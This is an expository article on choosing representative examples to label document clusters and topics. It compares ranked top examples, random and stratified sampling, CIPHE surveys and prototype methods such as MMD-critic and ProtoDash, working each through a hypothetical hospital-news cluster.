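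The measure's advantage is less clear for single items. In a test with coin sequences, its values correlated with students' ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a similarity measure and 0.87 for plain probability.

In 2011, Abbott, Heller and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*. They adapted the measure to score an image against a set of images. The score is roughly the logarithm of $P(d \mid D)/P(d)$, or how much more probable the image *d* becomes given the rest of its set *D*. A feature raises the score a good deal if it is common in the set but rare elsewhere, and hardly affects it if it is common everywhere. They compared this score with two simpler ones. The likelihood score uses only the numerator, and the prototype score counts how many features an image shares with the most typical combination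 in the set.

They used 50 categories of photographs, such as "coast", averaging 264 photographs each. For each category, they took the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs under each score and asked ten online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how good an example each photograph was.

| Score | Average rating of the top ten | Average rating of the bottom ten | Average correlation with ratings |
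|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood | 4.89 | 4.17 | 0.22 |
| Prototype | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.16 |
| Best possible choice of images | 6.02 | 2.93 | – |

The Bayesian score was significantly better than the other two at both ends. The prototype score, the closest of the three to measuring distance from a cluster's centre, did worst. All the correlations are low, partly because the scores used only colours and textures. Features extracted by modern networks would probably do better. The experiment is good evidence that comparing a group with its surroundings improves the choice of examples, but it is a poor guide to how well any fit score works today.

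### What changes further down the ranking?

A label can fit the highest-ranked items but not those ranked slightly lower. Researchers who interpret neural networks have studied this problem. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) presents a method that automatically names neurons in vision networks. The method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron most.

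In their main test with people, two evaluators judged whether the chosen word matched the ten images that activated a neuron most. The average score for 500 random neurons was 0.655, where 1 means yes, 0.5 maybe and 0 no. But the method chooses each word using only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, so the evaluators judged the words on some of the same images used to choose them.

In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng took the neurons that seemed easiest to interpret and sampled images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of their activations. The words matched the images from the top 0.1% quite well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include images of quite different things, only slightly related to the word. Neurons that responded to colours were more consistent across the range than those that responded to objects.

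The words may still have been right, because, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, their image collection has few pictures of each kind of object. If a collection of 50,000 images contains 100 spiders, the top 1% is 500 images, and at least 400 of them would show something else even for a perfect spider neuron. To tell a good label from a bad one, an analyst would have to know how many spiders the collection contains and how many of them rank near the top. The appendix shows only sample images, without counts.

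Images from the middle of the range can also show something that the top images don't. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. They deliberately made position a misleading clue to shape by putting squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right in about 60% of the training images. The six images that most strongly activated the output for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. They then drew six images at random from the middle of the range, around the point where the output changes from negative to positive. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere.

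The network had apparently begun to use position as evidence for a square, but position mattered only when the shape was unclear. Test accuracy did not reveal this, because at this level the misleading clue had slightly improved the network's results on images without it. Six images are very few, and O'Mahony and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the bias themselves.

O'Mahony and colleagues then applied the idea to a network trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training images showed blond men. They collected images from the middle of the range, removed those with doubtful labels and clustered the rest. One of the three clusters consisted of blond people with features that the network associated with men. Retraining the network's last layer on a balanced selection from the clusters raised accuracy on the worst-served group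 from 47.8% to 85.5%, although average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a second dataset, of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

These gains are stronger evidence than the six drawings that mid-range images contain something useful. However, they come from output neurons, where a mid-range value means that the network is uncertain. A document with a 40% share of a topic, by contrast, may be about two things. O'Mahony and colleagues left neurons in the inner layers to future work.

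### Can the top examples ever be enough?

There is a mathematical limit to what anyone can infer from the highest-scoring inputs alone. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studies feature visualisations, which are artificial images that a program optimises to activate a unit of a network as strongly as possible. Its theoretical analysis generously assumes that the user knows exactly which inputs activate the unit most and least, and how strong both activations are. It then examines whether the user can predict the activation for any other input.

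If activations range from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error from the extremes alone, because very different units can have the same extremes. Suppose two units both respond with 1 to a particular photo of a spaniel and with 0 to a photo of an empty road, but one responds to almost everything else with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. A user who knows only the extremes can't tell the two units apart, and so can't say whether the response to a new photo will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

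Knowing more about the unit helps less than one might expect. The result still holds if the user knows that the activation only rises as the input values rise. Prediction becomes reliable if the user knows that the function is constant, or that it is a straight line with a single input. If the user knows that the activation changes only slowly from one input to the next, they can sometimes tell which extreme a new input is closer to.

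Most real units are probably more predictable than the two in the example. A unit that responds strongly to one spaniel is likely to respond to others, and the top 0.1% of images in CLIP-Dissect did mostly match their labels. But the theorem rules out treating the top examples as proof of what a unit does, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and combining them with real examples from the data.

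## What does a random sample show that a ranked list hides?

Someone who has seen only a group's most extreme documents can't say much about the rest. A random sample may contain none of the group's best examples, but she knows how likely each document was to be included, so she can use it to estimate what share of the group fits the label and the size of any subgroup she notices.

These estimates rest on a general formula from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, use it to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers from a small number of hand-labelled images. For the purity of a label, it becomes

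$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the group, *S* is the sample, $z_i$ is 1 if the label fits document *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sample would include document *i*. A document that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 documents. If every document had the same chance, the formula gives the plain share of sampled documents that fit.

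The formula works only if every document had some chance of selection. In the hospital cluster, the reader of the ranked list had no chance of seeing the 990 articles below the top ten, so no weighting of those ten can produce an estimate for the rest.

### How many documents does it take to find a subgroup?

If she draws articles at random instead, each draw has a 90% chance of missing the veterinary articles. Ten draws all miss them with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so she has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, she needs to draw 29 articles. Staffing articles make up 45% of the cluster, so ten random articles include at least one of them 99.7% of the time, and four or five on average. She would very probably have rejected the label "hospital funding" after reading them.

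If a subgroup makes up a share *p* of the group, the chance that *n* random draws include at least one of its members is $1-(1-p)^n$. This formula treats the draws as independent, which is nearly true when the group is much larger than the sample.

| Subgroup's share of the group | Chance of seeing it in 10 draws | Chance of seeing it in 30 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
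| 45% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

A reader who sees only one veterinary article, such as a story about a cat's operation, may take it for a sorting error and not realise that there is a subgroup. The chance of seeing at least two is 26% in a random sample of ten articles and 82% in a sample of 30. But even one is enough to prompt a search for "vet" or "dog", which would quickly turn up more.

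### How pure is the label?

Suppose the reader now prefers the label "running hospitals" and draws 30 new articles to test it. Even if it fits all 30, it may not fit the whole cluster. If the label fails for a share *p* of the articles, the probability of finding no failures in 30 draws is $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so if she finds none, she can be 95% confident that the label fails for no more than about a tenth of the cluster. For larger samples with no failures, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

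Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting the statistician Hanley. They looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Ten random documents that all match a label are even weaker evidence, since the label could fail for up to 26% of the group.

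"Running hospitals" actually fits 90% of the cluster, so 30 draws will contain 27 matches on average. The interval in most statistics textbooks would then put the purity between 79% and 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this interval is also erratic in larger samples. With 100 draws, the nominal 95% interval contains the true proportion 95.2% of the time if that proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 0.107. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend one of two alternatives. The easier to calculate is the Wilson interval,

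$$\frac{X+\kappa^2/2}{n+\kappa^2} \pm \frac{\kappa\sqrt{n}}{n+\kappa^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{\kappa^2}{4n}}$$

where *X* is the number of matches, $\hat p$ is *X*/*n* and $\kappa$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 27 matches in 30, it runs from 74% to 97%.

The same method can correct a count. If 14 of 30 random articles are about funding, the Wilson interval is 30% to 64%. The reader who was going to report 1,000 articles on hospital funding can instead report about 470, with a range of roughly 300 to 640. The range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 450.

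### Which documents could the sample have included?

A random sample represents only the list it is drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The most obvious frame is the group's own members, each with the same chance of selection. This is the right frame for estimating purity and for any claim about the number of documents.

With a topic model, the analyst can instead weight each document's chance of being drawn by the topic's share of that document. Imagine a topic that makes up 90% of each of 100 articles about vaccination campaigns, and 10% of each of 900 articles that mention a vaccine while discussing travel or schools. If every article has an equal chance, about 10% of the sample will come from the campaign articles. If the draw is weighted by topic share, about 50% will, because the two sets contribute equally to the topic's total. The label "vaccination campaigns"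 fits 10% of the documents but 50% of the topic's presence in the collection. An analyst needs the first figure to count articles and the second to see where the topic mostly appears.

Weighting by share also avoids the need for a membership threshold, since documents with tiny shares are rarely drawn. Anyone who knows the weights could use Hoyle and colleagues' weighted draw of exemplars to estimate purity above their cut-off, but not below it, because documents there could not be selected.

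A sample from the whole corpus, rather than from the group alone, can show what the group has missed. Suppose the hospital cluster belongs to a corpus of 20,000 articles, and another 150 articles on hospital funding have ended up in a cluster about public spending. The hospital cluster then contains only 75% of the articles on hospital funding, and reading it would not reveal this. But a corpus-wide sample is an inefficient way to check, because only about 6 of 200 random articles would be about hospital funding.

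*Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) shows how leaving items out of a random draw can limit an otherwise careful check. A language model had assigned each abstract to a theme, or to "Other" if none fitted. The researchers drew 20% of the abstracts at random and ranked the three most suitable themes for each, without seeing the model's choice. But they excluded the abstracts in "Other" from the draw, so they could find papers in the wrong theme but not papers that the model had wrongly left without one.

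### Sampling from every band

According to Statistics Canada (2023), stratified sampling guarantees that all important groups appear in the sample, but the analyst must know which band, or stratum, every item belongs to. This requirement is already met here because the model has given every document a fit score.

Suppose the hospital cluster has three bands of fit scores, and the reader draws ten articles from each. The table assumes that each draw happens to match its band exactly.

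| Fit score | Articles in band | Funding, in ten draws | Staffing, in ten draws | Veterinary, in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 400 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Low | 500 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Simply adding up the columns would give 17 funding articles in 30, or 57%, which is too high because a tenth of the cluster supplied a third of the sample. To recover the overall share, she weights each band's share by the band's size, as in *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from an online textbook on sampling:

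$$P = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} P_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of documents in band *h* and $P_h$ is the share of them that match. For funding this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 45%, which is correct. The veterinary share rises from 7% to 10%, also correct.

The bands also show how purity varies across the ranking, which a single purity figure cannot. "Hospital funding" fits 90% of the high band but only 40% of the others, so the top of the ranking is a poor guide to the rest. An analyst who wants a purer group could use these figures to decide where to set the cutoff.

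However, drawing from each band in proportion to its size would estimate the overall share more precisely than drawing equal numbers, which takes too many articles from the small, uniform high band. For a sample of 30 articles, the variance formula in *Stratified Samples* (2012), a set of course notes, gives the funding estimate a standard error of 9.9 percentage points with ten articles from each band, 9.0 with articles drawn from the whole cluster without bands, and 8.5 with proportional draws of 3, 12 and 15 articles from the high, middle and low bands.

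Stratification helps more when the strata separate matches from failures well. Fogliato and colleagues formed strata from predictions of whether a classifier would be right about each image. To reach the same precision as simple random sampling, this method needed about a tenth of the labels on one image collection, about a fifth on another, and just as many on a third. Similarly, strata based on bands of fit scores should help if low-scoring documents fit the label less often, but not if the order is as unreliable as it was for the BERTopic topic on alcohol bills.

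Analysts can also use keywords to define strata. Pew Research Center's *How keyword oversampling can help with text analysis* (2021) describes projects on press releases and Facebook posts by members of the US Congress. The researchers wanted to train a model to recognise expressions of political support and disagreement. They worried that a random sample containing enough of these expressions would be too large to label, so they used keywords to oversample the relevant texts.

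This would work well for finding examples of a rare kind, such as the veterinary articles, but the estimate of how many there are can depend heavily on whether the keywords used for oversampling missed any. Suppose 120 articles in the hospital cluster contain "dog", "cat" or "pet", and 90 of these are veterinary. The other 880 articles include 10 more veterinary articles. If the reader draws 15 articles from each group, she will find about 11 veterinary articles in the first, each standing for 8 articles, so her estimate will be 88. There is about a one in six chance that the second draw also includes a veterinary article, which would stand for 59 articles and raise her estimate to 147.

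### Reading random samples with CIPHE

*CIPHE* (Eklund, Forsman and Drewes, 2024) turns reading cluster samples into a standard survey. Participants see the titles of ten texts from a cluster and can open any of them. They mark the texts that don't belong, name the group in their own words, and rate how easy both tasks were. The main measure, cluster precision, is the average share of texts that participants kept in the group.

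Eklund and colleagues tested the survey with 60 online workers and ten clusters of news articles. Two clusters were deliberately bad. One consisted of random articles, and the other combined five articles on legalising cannabis with five on computer data leaks. These two had the lowest precision, but the random cluster still scored between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on the instructions. The researchers suggest this happened because people tend to see patterns where there are none, and because many participants named the cluster something like "UK news", which was accurate.

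The measure can also understate how uniform a cluster is. No cluster scored 1.0, and in a very uniform cluster about American football players' protests, many participants seem to have picked an article at random to exclude. The survey may have encouraged this, because Eklund and colleagues replaced participants who never excluded anything.

Cluster precision isn't quite the same as the purity of a published label. Each participant makes up a name to fit the texts and then judges the texts against it, and a broader name excludes fewer texts. In the hospital cluster, a participant who wrote "medical care" might keep everything, while one who wrote "hospital staffing" would exclude more than half. To measure the purity of a particular label, the analyst would have to show participants that label and a new sample.

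A revised version appears in Eklund, Forsman and Drewes's *Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE*. It sets the number of texts with the formula

$$s = \frac{N\pi(1-\pi)}{(N-1)(\epsilon/z)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)}$$

where *N* is the size of the cluster, $\pi$ is the expected precision, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They recommend setting $\pi$ to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, a cluster of 1,000 documents needs 88 texts and a cluster of 10,000 needs only 96. Halving the margin to 5 points raises the first figure to 278.

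They applied this to about 23,000 articles that 13 UK publishers released over two weeks in October 2024. BERTopic had divided the articles into 36 clusters, plus one for those it could not place. They sampled 50 to 100 articles from each cluster, in sets of ten, and five people read each set. The 180 participants spent about 15 minutes each at £10 an hour, so their pay came to roughly £450. Median precision was close to 1 for clusters about a single event, such as the death of the singer Liam Payne, and nearer 0.8 for broad ones, such as food and drink or the weather.

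Having enough texts matters more than having several readers per text. If 50 people read the same ten articles, they may establish that nine of them fit, but that result is still compatible with a purity anywhere between 60% and 98%.

### Where keywords and texts gave different pictures

In another experiment, Eklund and colleagues compared random texts with keywords. They took seven clusters each from UK news, Wikipedia biographies and Yelp reviews. For each source, one group of 22 people read ten random texts per cluster, and another 22 saw ten keywords, one of which didn't belong. Both groups rated the clusters on three characteristics, such as whether the content provoked a negative emotion.

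The ratings differed significantly in 31 of 63 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about three. One cluster was about the cancellation of a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna because of a terror threat. The only hint of this in the keywords was "vienna", so people who saw them had little reason to think of anything but ordinary concerts. Another cluster contained reviews of ghost tours in New Orleans. The reviews were all positive, but words like "haunted" made the cluster seem more unpleasant than it was.

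Sometimes the keywords also obscured the theme. One cluster consisted of biographies of women writers. Many people who read the texts mentioned women when naming it, but only one person who saw the keywords did. The most common name in the keyword group was "education". Another cluster contained reviews of Reading Terminal Market in Philadelphia, and its keywords included "reading", "terminal" and "market" as separate words. That cluster had the worst score on the intruder test, although people who read the reviews found it highly coherent.

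Mostly, though, keywords were enough to identify the main theme. The experiment is good evidence that reading texts helps, but it can't show that random texts are better than top-ranked ones, because nobody read the top-ranked texts, and ten of those might also have revealed the terror threat.

A sample from a group needs something to compare it with. BERTopic's leftover cluster of Yelp reviews, which should have been a mix of unrelated reviews, scored higher than its cluster of vet reviews. Most of the Yelp reviews are about restaurants, so even the leftovers looked like a cluster of restaurant reviews. Eklund and colleagues suggest telling participants what the whole collection has in common and asking for something more specific. An analyst could also label a random sample from the whole corpus in the same way to see how often the label would fit by chance.

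### What random samples cost

Small random samples vary a good deal. In a fifth of ten-article samples from the hospital cluster, at least seven articles will be about the same subject, either funding or staffing. Two careful readers with different samples could easily disagree about which is the main subject. A worse problem is that small samples usually miss rare cases. A subgroup that makes up 1% of a cluster will be missing from 90% of ten-article samples and about 75% of 30-article samples. If that subgroup consists of complaints about injuries, a keyword search is a much better way to find it.

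Readers can't find a theme in some random samples, especially when the topic makes up only a small share of most of the documents drawn. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether random examples help people label groups more accurately, and whether they help language models that write labels from a handful of documents.

If an analyst draws a second random sample because the first was dull or confusing, and reports only the second, her examples are no longer a random sample. She can guard against this by fixing the sample size and random seed before she reads anything, and by counting every document drawn, including those that fit nothing.

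## How are prototypes and criticisms chosen?

Ten random articles from the hospital cluster will miss the veterinary clinics about a third of the time, because each draw ignores what is already in the sample. An algorithm can do better by comparing the articles with one another. It can look for a small set of prototypes that together resemble the whole cluster, and then for criticisms, which are the articles that the prototypes represent badly.

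A prototype method scores the chosen articles as a set, rather than scoring each one separately as in a ranked list. A second article about funding may therefore add nothing to the set, even if it fits the cluster as well as the first.

### Comparing a selection with the whole cluster

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a method that selects both prototypes and criticisms. The method needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two items. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster.

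The method uses these similarities to compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ. Here one collection is the cluster, with *n* documents, and the other is a selection *S* of *m* documents from it:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_i\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The three sums are the average similarities among the documents in the cluster, between the cluster and the selection, and among the selected documents. If the selection had exactly the same mix of documents as the cluster, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0.

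The average within the cluster doesn't depend on the selection. Making the MMD small is therefore the same as making this score large:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_i\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

In slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the two parts of the score relevancy and redundancy. The score rises when the chosen documents resemble the cluster and falls when they resemble one another.

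MMD-critic builds its set of prototypes greedily, each time adding the document that gives the highest score, because there are too many possible sets to try them all (about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten documents from 1,000). With a Gaussian kernel, the first prototype is the document with the highest average similarity to the cluster. That makes it much like the top document in a ranked list, but the two methods choose differently from the second document on.

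### The hospital cluster

Suppose two articles have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same subject and 0 if they are not. The average similarity to the cluster is then 0.45 for a funding article, 0.45 for a staffing article, and 0.10 for a veterinary article.

| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funding | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Two funding | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
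| One funding, one veterinary | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One funding, one staffing | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Two funding, one staffing | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| One of each | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With this similarity, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between each subject's share of the cluster and its share of the prototypes. The best pair has one article on funding and one on staffing, which rules out the label "hospital funding". For the third prototype, a second article on funding or staffing does slightly better than a veterinary one, because veterinary articles would then make up a third of the prototypes but only a tenth of the cluster.

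If the greedy search continues, the fifth prototype is a veterinary article. A set of ten has five articles on one hospital subject, four on the other and one on veterinary clinics. The prototypes are roughly in proportion to the size of each subject, as they would be on average in a random sample, but without the chance variation. A reader who sees only two or three prototypes still won't know about the veterinary articles.

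### Does the greedy search find the best set?

A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score starts at 0 for an empty set, never falls when the set grows, and has diminishing returns. Diminishing returns, also called submodularity, means that a document never adds more to the score of a large set than it would add to that of a smaller set inside it.

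Szabó (2017), in slides that share the paper's title too, lists four conditions under which the proof for MMD-critic works. No similarity is negative. Every document has the same positive similarity to itself. That self-similarity is greater than the document's similarities to all the others combined. Finally, no two different documents have a similarity above

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

where $k^*$ is the self-similarity.

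The invented similarity doesn't meet these conditions, because each funding article has a similarity of 1 with 449 others. In the table, the score also falls from 0.40 to 0.34 when the set grows from two articles to three.

Real clusters will hardly ever meet these conditions either. For 1,000 documents and a self-similarity of 1, the limit is about one billionth. Szabó points out that a Gaussian kernel gets below any such limit if the documents are all different and $\gamma$ is large enough. But every document is then unlike every other, and any ten would score about −0.098, so a guarantee of coming close to the best ten would be of little use. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the hospital cluster the greedy search does find the best pair and the best ten. It is a sensible shortcut, but an analyst shouldn't rely on the 63% guarantee.

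### Finding what the prototypes miss

MMD-critic chooses its criticisms after fixing the prototypes. In the implementation documented on deel-ai's *MMDCritic* page, the two steps maximise separate objectives.

The search for criticisms relies on another way of defining the MMD. Imagine giving every document a score by some smooth function, then comparing the average score in the cluster with the average in the selection. The MMD is the largest gap that any function of a limited size can produce. The function that produces it is known as the witness function, and up to a constant it is

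$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

This is the document's average similarity to the cluster minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where there are too few prototypes and negative where there are too many.

With one funding and one staffing prototype, the value is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for every funding or staffing article and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for every veterinary article. The veterinary articles have the largest absolute value, so one of them becomes the first criticism, and the three articles shown to the reader cover all three subjects.

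To choose a set *C* of several criticisms, MMD-critic maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)| + \log\det K_{C,C}$$

where $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms. The determinant keeps them varied. For two documents with a similarity of *s* and a self-similarity of 1, it is $1-s^2$, so its logarithm is 0 if they have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become copies.

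This term can easily outweigh the other. If two veterinary articles had a similarity of 0.5, choosing both would subtract 0.29 from the score, while the second would add only 0.10. The algorithm would choose a funding article as the second criticism, even though the prototypes already include one. Jitkrittum asks what would happen without the term. In the hospital cluster, every criticism would be a veterinary article. The criticisms would be repetitive, but a reader would be less likely to dismiss them as a sorting error.

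The absolute value causes a different problem. Suppose the three subjects make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the cluster, and the prototypes are one article on each of the two largest.

| Share of the cluster | Share of the prototypes | Witness value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

The middle group, which has a prototype and is over-represented, now has the largest absolute witness value. MMD-critic would choose one of its articles as the first criticism, before any from the group without a prototype. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms as the points with the largest witness values, without taking the absolute value. That version would not flag the middle group, but it would rate the largest group and the group without a prototype equally.

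### Prototypes with weights

The middle group is over-represented only because both prototypes count equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let each prototype have its own weight, which may not be negative. Their algorithm chooses prototypes and weights to maximise

$$\sum_j w_j\mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of document *j* to the cluster. At each step, ProtoDash adds the document with the highest value of $\mu_j - \sum_i w_i\,k(x_i,x_j)$ and then recalculates all the weights. That value is the witness function again, with the learned weights in place of equal ones and no absolute value. The document that the current prototypes leave most under-represented therefore becomes the next prototype.

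In the 60/30/10 cluster, the first two prototypes get weights of 0.6 and 0.3. The witness value is then 0 for both large groups and 0.10 for the group without a prototype, so the third prototype comes from that group. In the hospital cluster, the three prototypes are one article on each subject, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. These weights equal the subjects' shares, so the three articles and their weights would show a reader what the cluster contains and in what proportions. Real similarities are never this clean, so the weights would only roughly match the shares.

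Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms as the examples that are farthest from the prototypes or have the least weight. By that definition, the veterinary article could be both the third prototype and a criticism. They also prove a guarantee for any symmetric positive definite kernel, but how strong the guarantee is depends on the similarities in the data.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In a test with handwritten digits, Gurumoorthy and colleagues kept the pool of candidates the same and gradually changed the target dataset until it contained only one digit. As the target changed, the algorithm chose more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. An analyst could use this to find articles from last year's archive that best represent this year's cluster.

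*SPOT* (2021) also selects prototypes with a greedy search but replaces the MMD with optimal transport, which measures how far the data would have to move to reach the prototypes. Its objective is submodular.

### Covering the cluster

Other methods ask only that every document should have a prototype nearby. K-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses real items as centres, chooses the set *S* that minimises

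$$\sum_i \min_{j\in S} d(x_i,x_j)$$

the total distance from each document to its nearest prototype. If the distance is 0 within a subject and 1 across subjects, one funding and one staffing article leave a total of 100. Another funding article would not reduce it, but a veterinary one would bring it to 0. K-medoids therefore shows each subject once, while MMD-critic's third prototype repeats a common one. It is better at showing the range of a cluster, but the reader can't tell the common subjects from the rare one unless the software also prints how many documents are nearest to each prototype.

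Toponymy's facility location option works on much the same principle. Neither method takes any account of what lies outside the cluster.

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, do take account of it. Their method is for data with known categories, but a cluster can serve as a category. It draws a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each candidate and looks for a set of balls that covers as many members of the category as possible, covers as few outsiders as possible, and is small. The value of adding a candidate is

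$$\text{members newly covered} - \text{outsiders covered} - \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a small cost per prototype, usually 1/*n*, so that it only breaks ties. A greedy search adds the best candidate until none has a positive value. The analyst doesn't choose the number of prototypes directly but sets it through $\varepsilon$. Large balls cover the data with a few examples, and small ones need many.

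Bien and Tibshirani applied this method to 7,291 images of handwritten digits. It chose many more zeros than ones, although the two were about equally common, because people's zeros vary more. It picked sevens with and without a serif but avoided sevens that looked like ones.

Avoiding confusing cases helps teach someone to tell the categories apart, but it can hide what the reader of the hospital cluster needs to know. Suppose each ball covers all the articles on one subject, including those in other clusters. The public spending cluster contains 150 articles on hospital funding, and a cluster about pets contains 120 veterinary articles. A staffing prototype is then worth 450, a funding prototype 450 − 150, or 300, and a veterinary prototype 100 − 120, or −20. The search would stop after the first two, and the reader would never see a veterinary article.

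### Finding clusters and prototypes together

The methods above take the clusters as given, but the model in Kim, Rudin and Shah's *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015) simultaneously finds the clusters, a prototype for each and the features that matter in each.

Like LDA, the model generates each item from a mixture of clusters. Each cluster has a real item as its prototype and a list of important features. For each feature, the model draws the probabilities of the possible values from a Dirichlet distribution. If the feature is on the list, the parameters are $\lambda(1+c)$ for the prototype's value and $\lambda$ for each of the others, so the generated value usually matches the prototype's. If it is not on the list, the parameter is $\lambda$ for every value.

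Kim, Rudin and Shah illustrate this with 240 cartoon faces, using $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$. If a face could have three colours and colour was important to a cluster, the prototype's colour would have an average probability of 51/53, or 96%. If colour was unimportant, each colour would average a third. For one cluster, the model returned a green, square face and marked colour and shape as the important features. The researchers generated the faces by the process the model assumes, so the test favoured the model.

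If two examples are both red and round, a reader could check the model's list of important features to see whether colour or shape mattered. In the hospital cluster, a single article about a building grant would suggest the label "hospital funding". If the list included "surgeon", "patient" and "ward" but not "grant", the reader would have a reason to choose a broader label.

But one prototype per cluster can't show the range of items in it. If several items fit equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the prototype might easily have been an article on night shifts. The list of features is also harder to use for embeddings, since their individual coordinates usually have no meaning a reader could recognise.

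### Examples that would teach the right conclusion

Bayesian teaching starts from the reader. It assumes that a learner has several hypotheses in mind and updates their probabilities after seeing examples, and it favours the examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, write the probability that a teacher chooses a set of examples *D* to teach hypothesis *h* as

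$$P_T(D \mid h) \propto \frac{P(D\mid h)}{P(D)}$$

This is close to Tenenbaum and Griffiths's measure of a representative example, but the denominator here averages the probability of the examples over everything the learner considers possible, including *h* itself.

Suppose the reader of the hospital cluster thinks three hypotheses are equally likely: the cluster is all about funding, it is half funding and half staffing, or it has the true shares of 45% funding, 45% staffing and 10% veterinary articles. After seeing three funding articles, she would give the true shares a probability of 7%. Two funding articles and one staffing article would raise that to 42%. One article on each subject would raise it to 100%, because a veterinary article is impossible under the other two hypotheses.

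The result depends heavily on which hypotheses she considers. If she also thought that the three subjects might be equally common, seeing one article on each would lead her to give the true hypothesis a probability of only 35%. She treats the examples as random draws, so a veterinary article among three suggests to her that such articles are common. Seeing ten articles, exactly one of them veterinary, would raise the probability to 82%.

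Eaves and Shafto applied the method to LDA. They simulated a small artificial model with three topics and gave a learning algorithm one to four documents of 20 words each, either drawn at random or generated for teaching. The algorithm recovered the topics more accurately from the teaching documents. The advantage was greatest with very few documents and had largely disappeared with four, when random documents were more likely to cover all three topics.

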